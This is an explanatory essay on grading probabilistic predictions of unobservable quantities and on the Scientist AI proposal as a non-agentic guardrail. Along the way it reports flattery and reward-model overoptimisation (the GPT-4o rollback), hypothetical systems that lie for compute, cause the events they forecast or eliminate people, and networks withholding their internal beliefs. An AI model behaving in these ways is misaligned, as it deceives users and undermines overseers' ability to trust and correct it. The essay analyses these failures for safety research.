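# Scoring and verifying an AI trained to infer truths that cannot be observed

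## Observable outcomes, hidden variables and what it means to check an answer

Probabilistic prediction means answering a question with a probability instead of a yes or a no. Many such questions concern observables, quantities whose value somebody records or will record, such as whether it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030 or whether a patient survives an operation. Others concern latent variables, quantities that are part of a model of the data but whose value nobody records, such as whether a witness lied or whether an AI agent is working towards something other than its assigned task. People can only infer a latent variable from the traces it leaves.

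The difference matters when grading answers, because a probability of rain can be checked against that day's weather, while a probability that the witness lied can never be checked against an observed outcome. Some proposals for safe AI, most notably the Scientist AI of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, would still train a system to produce probabilities of the second kind. Part of the case for these proposals is that this target is more precise than any statement of human values.

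### Grading a forecast of something observable

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number. Write q for the probability that a forecaster reports for a yes/no event, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The two best-known rules are:

- Brier score: S(q, y) = (q − y)²
- Log score: S(q, y) = −ln q if y = 1, and −ln(1 − q) if y = 0

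The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better. Some papers reverse the sign, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, where the forecaster maximises the score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and the log score to Good in 1952. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open now grades its participants by the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

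The property that Brier was after now goes by the name of propriety. Suppose the forecaster's real probability for the event is p. The penalty that the forecaster should expect from reporting q is

E(p, q) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the real probability, that is, if E(p, p) ≤ E(p, q) for every q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only at q = p. For the Brier score a line of algebra gives

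E(p, q) = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term does not depend on the report. The second is the expected loss added by reporting q instead of p. Dawid and Musio (2014) call this excess the discrepancy in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. For the log score, it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when q equals p.

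The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely. The last column is for a naive rule, where the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome.

| Reported probability | Brier score | Log score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.220 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
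| 95% | 0.2725 | 0.935 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under either proper rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should expect a larger penalty for reporting 95% than for reporting 70%. With the Brier score, the higher report reduces the penalty by 0.0875 if the event happens but increases it by 0.4125 if it does not, which the forecaster expects three times in ten. Even reporting 50% would give a lower expected penalty than reporting 95%. Under plain distance, the expected penalty keeps falling as the report rises to 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration and is therefore improper.

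All of this concerns what the forecaster expects. The grader does not know p and sees only the outcome, and one outcome shows little, since a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. The usual remedy, as Waghmare and Ziegel describe it, is to average the score over many forecasts and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. The grader still cannot tell from that average how far the winner is from the best possible probabilities, because the term p(1 − p) remains unknown. But the term is the same for two forecasters who answer the same questions, so it cancels when their averages are compared.

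Different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose 99 events out of 100 happen. Someone who reports 100% every time has an average Brier score of 0.01, and someone who reports 80% every time has 0.046, where lower is better. The log score reverses the order because it gives an infinite penalty for a single miss at 100%.

Calibration is a popular but weaker substitute for a proper score. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that claims given 80% are true 80% of the time. A system that reports the overall base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but, as Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, carries no information about any particular case.

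### A claim with three sources

In other cases, nobody ever finds out whether a claim is true. For example, three sources might report on a yes/no claim about what two people agreed at an unrecorded meeting. Before hearing the sources, an analyst gives the claim a probability of 50%. Each source is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the sources make their errors independently.

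These assumptions amount to a generative model, a description of how latent variables arise and how they produce the observed data. One part of it is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before anyone has seen the data: 50% for "true" and 50% for "false". The other part is the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data that did turn up. If all three sources assert the claim, the likelihood is 0.8³ = 0.512 on the hypothesis that it is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 on the hypothesis that it is false. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the data into account:

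P(true | reports) = P(reports | true) · P(true) / P(reports)

The denominator is the total probability of the reports, P(reports | true) · P(true) + P(reports | false) · P(false). With equal priors, the factor of one half cancels, and the posterior is 0.512/0.520, or 98.5%. If two sources assert the claim and the third denies it, the posterior is 0.128/0.160, or 80%, the same as for a single assertion, because one assertion and one denial cancel out.

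The same model also makes predictions that somebody can grade. After three assertions, the probability that a fourth source of the same quality would also assert the claim is 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2, or about 79%. We can compare this prediction with what the fourth source reports, but we still have no outcome against which to check the 98.5% probability that the claim is true.

On the stated assumptions, 98.5% is the best answer even if the truth is never observed. It has the lowest expected penalty under any strictly proper scoring rule, and calculating that expectation requires only the model. But without a series of observed outcomes, we can't check whether a given system's answers are any good or whether the assumptions were right.

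### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate posteriors of this kind for statements about the world in general, and would have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two components: a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the observations, and an inference machine, which takes a question with its context and returns the probability of an answer. The system is meant to speed up research and to act as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is still developing it, with 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing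 from Canada and Germany*. The system needs latent targets because most of the available data consists of things people said, which the design calls communication acts, and people make mistakes and lie. A system that learned only to predict what people say would learn the 79% in the example above, while its users want the 98.5%. A guardrail also needs latent targets, because harm can depend on what an agent intends. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things to which one can at best assign an inferred probability.

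### What to compare an answer with

Suppose a trained system receives the three assertions and answers 90%. Whether that is a good answer depends on the standard.

Users care most about how close an answer is to the truth. The claim is either true or false, so a perfect answer would be 100% or 0%. By this standard, 90% beats 98.5% whenever the claim is false, which happens once in 65 times after three assertions. Nobody can make this comparison, because nobody can observe whether the claim is true.

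An answer of 90% is too low when measured against the posterior of 98.5%. The excess Brier penalty is (0.985 − 0.90)², about 0.007, whether or not the claim is true. A system that answers 98.5% has made no error by this standard, even if all three sources were wrong. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two standards by writing P\* for the unknown true distribution and Pₙ for the posterior after n pieces of data. They write Q for the trained system's approximation of Pₙ. By honesty they mean closeness to Pₙ, so an honest answer depends on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the answer's consequences. They concede that Pₙ can itself be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a class of models that leaves out the true process. More computation can bring Q closer to Pₙ but cannot correct these errors. Their safety theorem is also relative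 to Pₙ, and they treat whether Pₙ captures the hazards that matter as a separate question.

The network may also contain an internal estimate that differs from its stated answer. On the stated model, a probability of 90% for the claim implies 74% for an assertion from a fourth source. If the system answers 90% about the claim but 79% about the fourth source, its predictions probably depend on an internal estimate closer to 98.5%, which it has not reported. Researchers often call such an estimate the system's belief. Getting a system to report it faithfully is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. The Scientist AI design tries to reduce the problem by making the system reason through explicit sentences to which it assigns probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is a partial answer, since a network could hold information that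 never appears in any sentence. Even a faithful report can be far from the posterior, as when the internal estimate is 60% and the system answers 60%.

### Specified, scored and verified

When someone calls a training target precise, they may mean only that the objective is specified, meaning it has a definite best answer. The three-source question meets this standard because anyone who accepts the 50% and the 80% must arrive at 98.5%. For the Scientist AI, the 2026 paper requires a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, which makes the posterior its unique optimum. Nobody can observe an agent's intention, but "the posterior probability of this intention is below 5%" is still a mathematical claim that is true or false once the prior and the data are fixed.

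An answer can be scored only if someone can measure how close it comes to the best answer, and a definite best answer may still be impossible to calculate in practice. With three sources and one hidden claim, the calculation takes a single division. With 100 hidden yes/no statements, calculating the posterior directly may require summing over 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, around 10³⁰. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. It is fairly easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but much harder to work back from wet grass to rain, because the cause could also be snow, sleet, sprinklers or something else the question left out. They therefore propose approximating the posterior with a neural network, and argue that the approximation improves as computing power grows. That claim is about the limit and doesn't measure the error in a network trained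 with a finite computing budget.

Ordinary classifiers have a related problem. Outside simulations, as Ferrer and Ramos observe, nobody has the true posterior to compare their outputs with. But a proper scoring rule can instead use each test case's label, the class the case belongs to. A latent variable has no such labels, though one can still score the system's predictions about observables, such as the fourth source's report. A good score on those predictions is evidence about the hidden claim only to the extent that the model correctly connects the observables to it.

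An answer can be verified if someone can establish both that the system reached the best answer, to within a known error, and that the answer means what the questioner asked. For a question about rain in Montreal, looking out of the window on the day both shows the outcome and settles what the question meant. When a claim can't be observed, its meaning needs separate evidence. A system might use the words "the claim is true" to mean something closely related, such as that well-informed people would endorse the claim, and in most cases the two would get similar probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that phrasing a sentence as a fact about the world does not fix its meaning, which has to come from how the sentence connects to the rest of the evidence. They list as an assumption that these meanings are adequate, and suggest testing it with paraphrases, contradictions and pairs of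 sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report that somebody stated it.

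## The claim that prediction is a more precise target than human values

It is easy to give a training objective a definite best answer. A rule that penalises a system by the squared distance between its answer and 50% has exactly one optimum, but it would train the system to answer 50% to every question. An objective for hidden variables must meet two further conditions before it can support a case for safety. Training must penalise wrong answers, so that optimisation moves the system towards the best answer, and that answer must address the question people meant to ask. Part of the case for the Scientist AI is that prediction can come closer to meeting these conditions than any statement of human values.

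### The argument

Bengio and his co-authors make the argument in pieces, across several works. For observables, where it is strongest, it runs as follows:

1. A strictly proper scoring rule has a known optimum, which is the forecaster's real probability for the event.
2. The event supplies the grade, so no judge has to like the answer.
3. A wrong answer that pleases people therefore gains nothing, and the forecaster should expect it to cost something.
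4. Nobody can write down human values as a function with a known optimum. Developers have to use a stand-in, such as people's ratings, and an answer can get a high rating because it flatters the rater.
5. The harder a system optimises a stand-in, the further it can move from what people wanted. The harder it optimises a proper score, the closer it comes to the right probabilities.
6. Prediction is therefore a more precise target than human values, and a safer one to optimise hard.

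Bengio said in a 2026 interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI's objective is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor". This claim is about posterior probabilities, so it doesn't depend on anyone observing an outcome, whereas the scoring-rule version does.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a single optimum is safer, because if several answers scored equally well, a system could choose among them based on their effect on the world. There is no single optimum when a question assumes something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, and in that case both its parts are zero, so any answer fits. Developers would therefore have to screen out contradictory questions.

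Bengio and colleagues state the objection to judges most clearly in the 2026 paper, where they complain that current training rewards a system for how its outputs affect evaluators. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary of that paper, contrasts rewarding answers that users approve of with rewarding only the explanatory power of a system's hypotheses.

The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty of writing values down with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. A foolproof list of unacceptable behaviours could be exponentially long, and anything shorter leaves loopholes, as tax law does. Some proposals for provably safe AI need a formula that returns 1 if a harmful event happens and 0 otherwise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio calls such a formula "essentially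 impossible" in domains that involve humans and society. He also doesn't want people to label examples of harm instead. In an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he argued that a system would too easily overfit the labels, learning the particular examples and missing what they have in common.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a stand-in for a goal stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a story, probably invented, about a nail factory. The factory made many tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, then huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight.

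### How developers train on values today

Developers train models using comparisons between responses rather than a formula for human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. They then adjust the main model so that its responses score highly. Some developers also use written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses against a list of principles, and its choices replace some of the human ones.

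Training on human judgements has an advantage over any rulebook, because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. But the labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, reports that two labellers agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

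Labellers could agree 73% of the time for two different reasons, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which applies. In the first case, each comparison has one right answer and labellers make independent mistakes. Each labeller would then be right about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. These labellers resemble the three sources in the earlier example, who report on a fact with some error. In the second case, nobody makes a mistake, and on each comparison 84% of people prefer one response while 16% prefer the other. There is then no fact for labellers to be wrong about, and a developer who trains on the majority choice has decided whose preferences count.

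A further problem is that optimising a language model against a reward model can eventually make its responses worse even as their scores rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell.

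One of their methods was to generate n responses and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. For this method, the gain in true quality closely followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to zero, and the optimisation has achieved nothing. Larger reward models reached a higher peak.

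This experiment measures only what happens when a reward model imperfectly copies a judge that is, by construction, never wrong. Human judges can also approve of things that are not good for them. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reported that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its standard tests before the release had generally looked good.

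### How well the argument holds for observables

The claim that prediction is a more precise target than human values mostly holds when someone records the outcome. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether drizzle counts as rain, but people can settle that before the forecast, and it has little to do with whether they like the answer.

The claim about optimising hard needs more care. A grader can measure only the average score over a finite set of cases, which is itself a stand-in for the expected score. A system that memorised the outcomes of past events would score perfectly on them but might be useless on new ones. Bengio and colleagues describe overfitting as a relative of Goodhart's law, with performance on the training set as the stand-in. Their remedy is to keep many hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probability, rather than settle on one that happens to fit. This is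 an argument for Bayesian inference, and it goes beyond what a proper score guarantees.

A proper score also stops protecting against manipulation if the forecaster can influence the event, because propriety assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event's probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bank has a 30% chance of failing. An honest report has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. But if announcing a 100% chance of failure would start a run and bring the bank down, that announcement has a penalty of zero. The score is still proper in the textbook sense, but it rewards the forecaster for causing the failure.

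Bengio described an extreme version to 80,000 Hours, in which a system rewarded for good predictions over the whole future might lie in the short term to get more computing power, or make the world easier to predict by getting rid of the people in it. He attributes this danger to reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of past data, and nothing that happens as a result of its answers would feed back into the same training run. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. If it works, the protection comes from the training setup, so a developer could keep the same scoring rule and still lose the protection.

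Measuring an outcome exactly doesn't make it a safe goal either. The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical AI that is told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases and does so by eliminating all life. Prevalence is observable, so the result could be scored accurately. A system that only forecasts prevalence could use the same statistics but would have no reason to lower the number.

### A reward model is a forecaster too

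The most common way to train a reward model is to make it predict people's choices. If it gives response A the number r(A) and response B the number r(B), its probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A reward model gives each of two responses a number, and the difference between the numbers determines its forecast of which response a person will prefer. The training penalty is the log score of this forecast against the person's actual choice, so reward model training already uses a strictly proper scoring rule. If 70% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the average penalty is lowest when A's number exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The optimum is known, the choices are observable, and developers can test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen.

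The formula restricts which choices the model can represent. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. No three numbers assigned to A, B and C can reproduce this pattern, and the best fit makes all three equal and predicts 50% for every pair. This restriction isn't specific to values, since a weather forecaster would have the same problem if its class of models left out the real process.

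The scoring rule therefore cannot be what makes prediction a more precise target than human values. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one. A reward model that predicts 60% has forecast their choices very accurately. But the forecast measures which answer labellers prefer, not which is correct. If developers treat it as a measure of quality and train another model to maximise it, that model will learn to give the flattering answer.

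A defender of the precision argument can reply that this supports the proposal, because the prediction was accurate and the damage came from maximising. That is a fair argument against using reward models as goals. It doesn't show that a predictor will be precise about correctness, since correctness, unlike the labellers' choices, often can't be observed.

### Where the world returns no grade

Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that there is no ground truth for most of the topics people would like the Scientist AI to make predictions about, such as what people actually want. Predictions on these topics cannot be scored against an observed outcome, so the argument's second premise does not hold for them.

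Even when the truth cannot be observed, prediction remains a more precise target than human values in some respects. Once the prior and the data are fixed, the posterior is still a unique best answer. Nobody's approval enters the training signal, so the system has no direct incentive to flatter. But training does not necessarily penalise a wrong answer, as it would a bad weather forecast. In the example with three sources, an answer of 90% contradicts the stated assumptions, which imply 98.5%, and a training objective can penalise the contradiction even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. This works because the assumptions are fixed. A system that also learns how reliable the sources are can remove the contradiction by changing either its answer or its assumptions.

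Bengio and colleagues' results are weaker for hidden variables than for observable ones. They call a result a "proposition" when they derive it formally and a "claim" when they rely partly on informal argument. Their proposition is that, with enough computation, the system's probabilities for observable statements converge to the posterior. For unobservable statements, their claim is only that the system will correctly estimate whether the posterior lies inside or outside a specified interval. That could be enough for a guardrail, which only has to determine whether the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. However, the claim doesn't address whether the posterior itself is close to the truth.

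Bengio connects the posterior to the truth by assuming that explanations in terms of real properties predict the data better than explanations in terms of what people say. If many people say that the Earth is flat, a good model should explain this by their beliefs and their social group, because a flat Earth would conflict with too much other evidence. The assumption is plausible for the shape of the Earth, where measurements are plentiful. It is harder to judge for a person's private intentions, because several accounts of what the person was thinking may predict their behaviour equally well.

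Human values also come back in through the questions that a guardrail has to answer. Bengio's proposal is to leave "harm" in ordinary language and let the system spread its probability over the plausible meanings. For illustration, suppose a proposed action gets these estimates:

| Reading of "harm" | Probability that this reading is the intended one | Probability that the action causes harm in this sense |
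|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 60% | 0.1% |
| Injury or financial loss | 30% | 0.5% |
| Injury, financial loss or deception | 10% | 40% |

The average probability of harm is about 4.2%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the action. If the broadest reading had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, and the other two kept their proportions, the average would be about 0.6% and the guardrail would allow the action. The 2025 paper suggests a more cautious rule, which blocks an action if any plausible reading of the safety requirement puts the risk above the threshold. Someone must then decide whether a reading with a probability of 1% counts as plausible.

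This is an improvement on a single fixed definition of harm, because a system that is unsure what people mean will tend to be cautious. But it turns the problem of specifying values into a problem of inferring them, mostly from what people have said and partly from the prior. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that are determinately true or false. Bengio also regards the threshold as a normative choice that society has to make. The probabilities in the middle column are supposed to come from the system, and no later event will show whether the broadest reading should have been given 10% or 1%.

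## Fixing the target: the data, the hypotheses and the prior

A posterior depends on the data, on the hypotheses that could explain them, and on how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. In the example with three sources, an analyst who starts at 50% should end up at 98.5% after hearing the three assertions, but one who starts at 1% should end up at only 39%. Anyone who wants to train a system towards the posterior must settle these inputs first, which may bring back some of the value judgements the posterior was supposed to avoid.

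### Turning records into statements

The Scientist AI design treats the world as a vast collection of yes/no variables, each named by a sentence that is either true or false. "Hello!" does not qualify, and neither does "Red is the best color", which Bengio and colleagues read as expressing a preference. Both can be made to qualify by adding context, since it is either true or false that Yoshua said hello, or that he prefers red to other colors.

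Before training, a processing step called epistemic contextualization would rewrite every record in one of two forms. A factual statement reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven theorem. A communication act reports that a named source said something, with the place and date. One of the paper's examples comes from the Flat Earth Society, which states in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system would store the fact that the society said this in 2025, but whether the Earth accelerates upward would remain a latent variable. In a talk about the design, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says that most records would become communication acts by default, including claims in scientific papers.

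This rewriting lets developers train on false text without telling the system anything false. Under a further rule, whenever a source makes a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as a possible cause of the source making it, alongside others such as the source's motives. The system therefore has to give the claim a probability even in fields where nobody has verified anything.

The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and the boundary between verified facts and communication acts is not always clear. The paper treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but it counts scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts. Somebody has to decide when a theory is established well enough to be treated as a verified fact.

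Moral claims raise a different difficulty. If someone says that torture is wrong, everybody can agree that the person said it, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that recording the statement does not commit the designer to a position in moral philosophy. But the rule about causes raises the question of such a commitment again, because "torture is wrong" can be a latent variable only if it is true or false, which some philosophers deny.

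The system must also account for why the dataset contains these records and not others. Suppose six sources know about the unrecorded meeting, and any source who thinks the claim is false keeps quiet. If three assert the claim and three stay silent, the evidence cancels out and the posterior drops from 98.5% to 50%. The design therefore also treats the selection of each record as a variable, so the system conditions on both what a record states and the fact that someone collected it.

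### A definite answer about something nobody observes

Write Dₙ for the n records in the dataset and P₀ for the prior. The posterior probability of a statement y, given some context x, is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ),

which is a single number as long as the denominator is above zero. This is why Bengio and colleagues can treat "Pₙ(y | x) is below b", for a threshold b such as 5%, as a determinate mathematical claim even when nobody can observe y. With enough computation, a system should get such claims right, except in the knife-edge case where the posterior equals b exactly. Bengio uses the same device for future harm, replacing "harm will occur" with "the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95".

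The three-source example shows what this definiteness depends on. Take the statement "the posterior probability of the claim is below 95%". With a prior of 50% it is false, because the posterior is 98.5%. With a prior of 1% the posterior is

(0.01 × 0.512) / (0.01 × 0.512 + 0.99 × 0.008) = 0.00512/0.01304,

or about 39%, so the statement is true. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and no fact about the three reports settles which of them is right. The target is definite, but only relative to a prior.

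The 2025 paper takes its prior from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. The theory's probabilities are well defined, but no algorithm can calculate them exactly, because it would have to determine which programs ever produce an output. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how far a finite computation falls short of Pₙ.

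### Shorter theories get a head start

The hypotheses in the Scientist AI are causal models, programs that specify how each variable depends on others and on chance. Every model receives a positive prior, and shorter models receive more. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the prior fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down:

P₀(theory) ∝ 2^(−length in bits).

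A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable. In the three-source example, each assertion multiplies the odds on the claim by four, which is two bits of evidence, so five such assertions would offset the ten-bit difference.

This is a version of Occam's razor, and it is appealing because nobody has to decide how likely people are to lie. But the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. Suppose "the sources copied one another" takes three bits in one language, which gives copying a prior of 1/8, and ten bits in another, which gives it a prior of 1/1,024. The remaining probability goes to the sources being independent. If the sources copied, their three assertions count as only one. The posterior for the claim is then 94.5% in the first language and 98.4% in the second, so whether "the posterior is below 95%" is true depends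 on the choice of language.

A standard result limits the disagreement. If each language can express any program, a fixed-length translator converts one into the other, so the length of a theory differs between them by at most a constant c. The priors then differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. The constant is the same for all theories, but it can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of languages, because anyone can invent a language with a very short name for a favourite theory.

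The Scientist AI would state its theories in natural language, mathematics and code. English has short words for lying and envy because people often needed to talk about them. A prior based on English sentences would therefore favour explanations that people have found worth naming. This may help when the subject is human behaviour, but the prior would still reflect human interests. The 2025 paper calls the choice of language an important question and leaves open whether Bayesian methods are agnostic enough about which theories to consider.

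A prior that treats everything equally would not avoid the problem. In his talk, Bengio assumes that somebody supplies "a fairly uninformed flat prior", but there are many ways of being flat. Take 100 yes/no statements about similar cases. If all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers are equally probable, then learning that 99 of the statements are true leaves the last one at 50%, and the system can never learn from experience. If instead every possible number of true statements from 0 to 100 is equally probable, the last one has a probability of 100/101, or 99%. (There is also no flat prior over an infinite list of programs, since equal positive shares would add up to more than 100%.)

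### How data outweigh a prior

People usually defend Bayesian methods by arguing that enough data make the prior unimportant. The table shows how far the claim's posterior probability rises when every source asserts the claim and each source is still right 80% of the time.

| Unanimous assertions | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1% | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.0001% |
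| 1 | 80% | 3.9% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 39% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 51% |

The odds of the first two analysts always differ by a factor of 99. Their probabilities converge because, once the odds are in the thousands, a factor of 99 hardly changes the probability. An analyst who starts at exactly zero stays there, whatever the sources report.

Two classic theorems generalize this. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior converges to the truth if one of the hypotheses is true and unlimited data would show which one. The only possible exceptions are a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero. These exceptions can be a serious problem when the unknown is a continuous quantity. In the Scientist AI design, the hypotheses are a list of programs that each have a positive prior, so none of them can be an exception.

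In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two forecasters who see the same data. If neither gives a positive probability to anything the other considers impossible, each should be certain that their forecasts of all future data will converge as the data accumulate. The theorem holds even if neither forecaster is right. But it covers only future data, and two forecasters can agree on every future record while disagreeing about a hidden cause, if both causes would produce the same records.

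Bengio and colleagues adopt requirements similar to Doob's. They assume that at least one correct causal model is among the hypotheses, and that a growing dataset eventually carries as much information about the causal model as all observable facts would. Both assumptions concern the limit, but the system trains on a fixed, finite dataset.

A simpler argument shows how much a bad prior can cost in the meantime. A Bayesian forecaster's probability for the observed data is an average over all theories, so it is at least the prior of the true theory multiplied by the probability that theory gives the data. Taking logarithms,

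total log penalty ≤ penalty of the true theory − ln P₀(true theory).

If the claim is true, an analyst who gave it a prior of 1% will therefore score at most ln 100, or about 4.6 points, lower than someone who knew the truth. This limit applies to the total over all predictions of what sources will report, however many there are. With a prior of 50%, the limit is about 0.7 points. A language that makes the true theory 100 bits longer raises the limit by 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points.

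This is a strong guarantee for a forecaster who makes millions of predictions about observables. It is less comforting for someone who needs one important answer, because all the losses can come early. It also bounds only the errors in predicting the reports, while the question was about the claim.

### A prior that protects itself from evidence

Bad priors can be much more harmful to an agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises its expected reward under a description-length prior over all computable environments. Some choices of language give high prior probability to an environment in which any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows that policy, even if it is a poor one, as long as it expects at least a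 small reward from it, so it never finds out that departing would have been safe.

The result does not carry over directly to the Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed dataset and cannot avoid evidence by choosing its actions. The bound on total penalties still applies to it. However, a guardrail could have a related problem. It blocks harmless kinds of action that the prior makes look dangerous, so nobody records what would have happened. If the prior instead makes a dangerous action look harmless, the action goes ahead and any visible harm enters the next dataset. It would therefore tend to be easier to discover that a guardrail is too permissive than that it is too strict, but only after the harm has occurred.

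### Can a probability be free of values?

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this question, under the name of inductive risk, since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

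Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that the scientist's job is to report the probabilities of hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. He thought others should decide what to do, because the same hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake can do more harm in some than in others. The Scientist AI follows this division of labour, since people would choose the guardrail's threshold.

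Rudner anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right probability, so the question of whether the evidence is sufficient arises again. This objection is weak against a well-defined posterior, since 39% follows from the analyst's inputs by arithmetic. It is stronger against the inputs, because someone had to accept them.

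Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) develops the argument in that direction. In one of its cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. A pathologist risks overstating the danger by calling a borderline slide malignant, or understating it by calling the slide benign. Pathologists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability, so they still face it even if they leave the final decision to others.

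A partial answer to Douglas is for the Scientist AI to store each pathologist's verdict as a communication act and treat the true state of the liver as a latent variable. The judgement then becomes part of the prior on how pathologists make mistakes, where more data may correct it. Treating records as testimony by default still depends on a judgement about which error is worse. Treating a reliable measurement as mere testimony wastes information, but treating a false report as verified builds a falsehood into the target, so it is sensible to prefer the first error.

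Later work has looked for value judgments in the probabilities themselves. Eric Winsberg argues in *Values and Uncertainties in the Predictions of Global Climate Models* (2012) that climate modellers put more effort into the quantities people cared about most, such as global mean temperature. Probabilities based on those models reflect a long history of these priorities, and nobody can now separate out their influence.

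Something similar happens in the Scientist AI design. Bengio and colleagues say that the definition of harm affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system, but they also require training to give a minimum weight to questions about that harm. The minimum weight doesn't change the best answers, but it influences which answers a network with limited computing power will get right.

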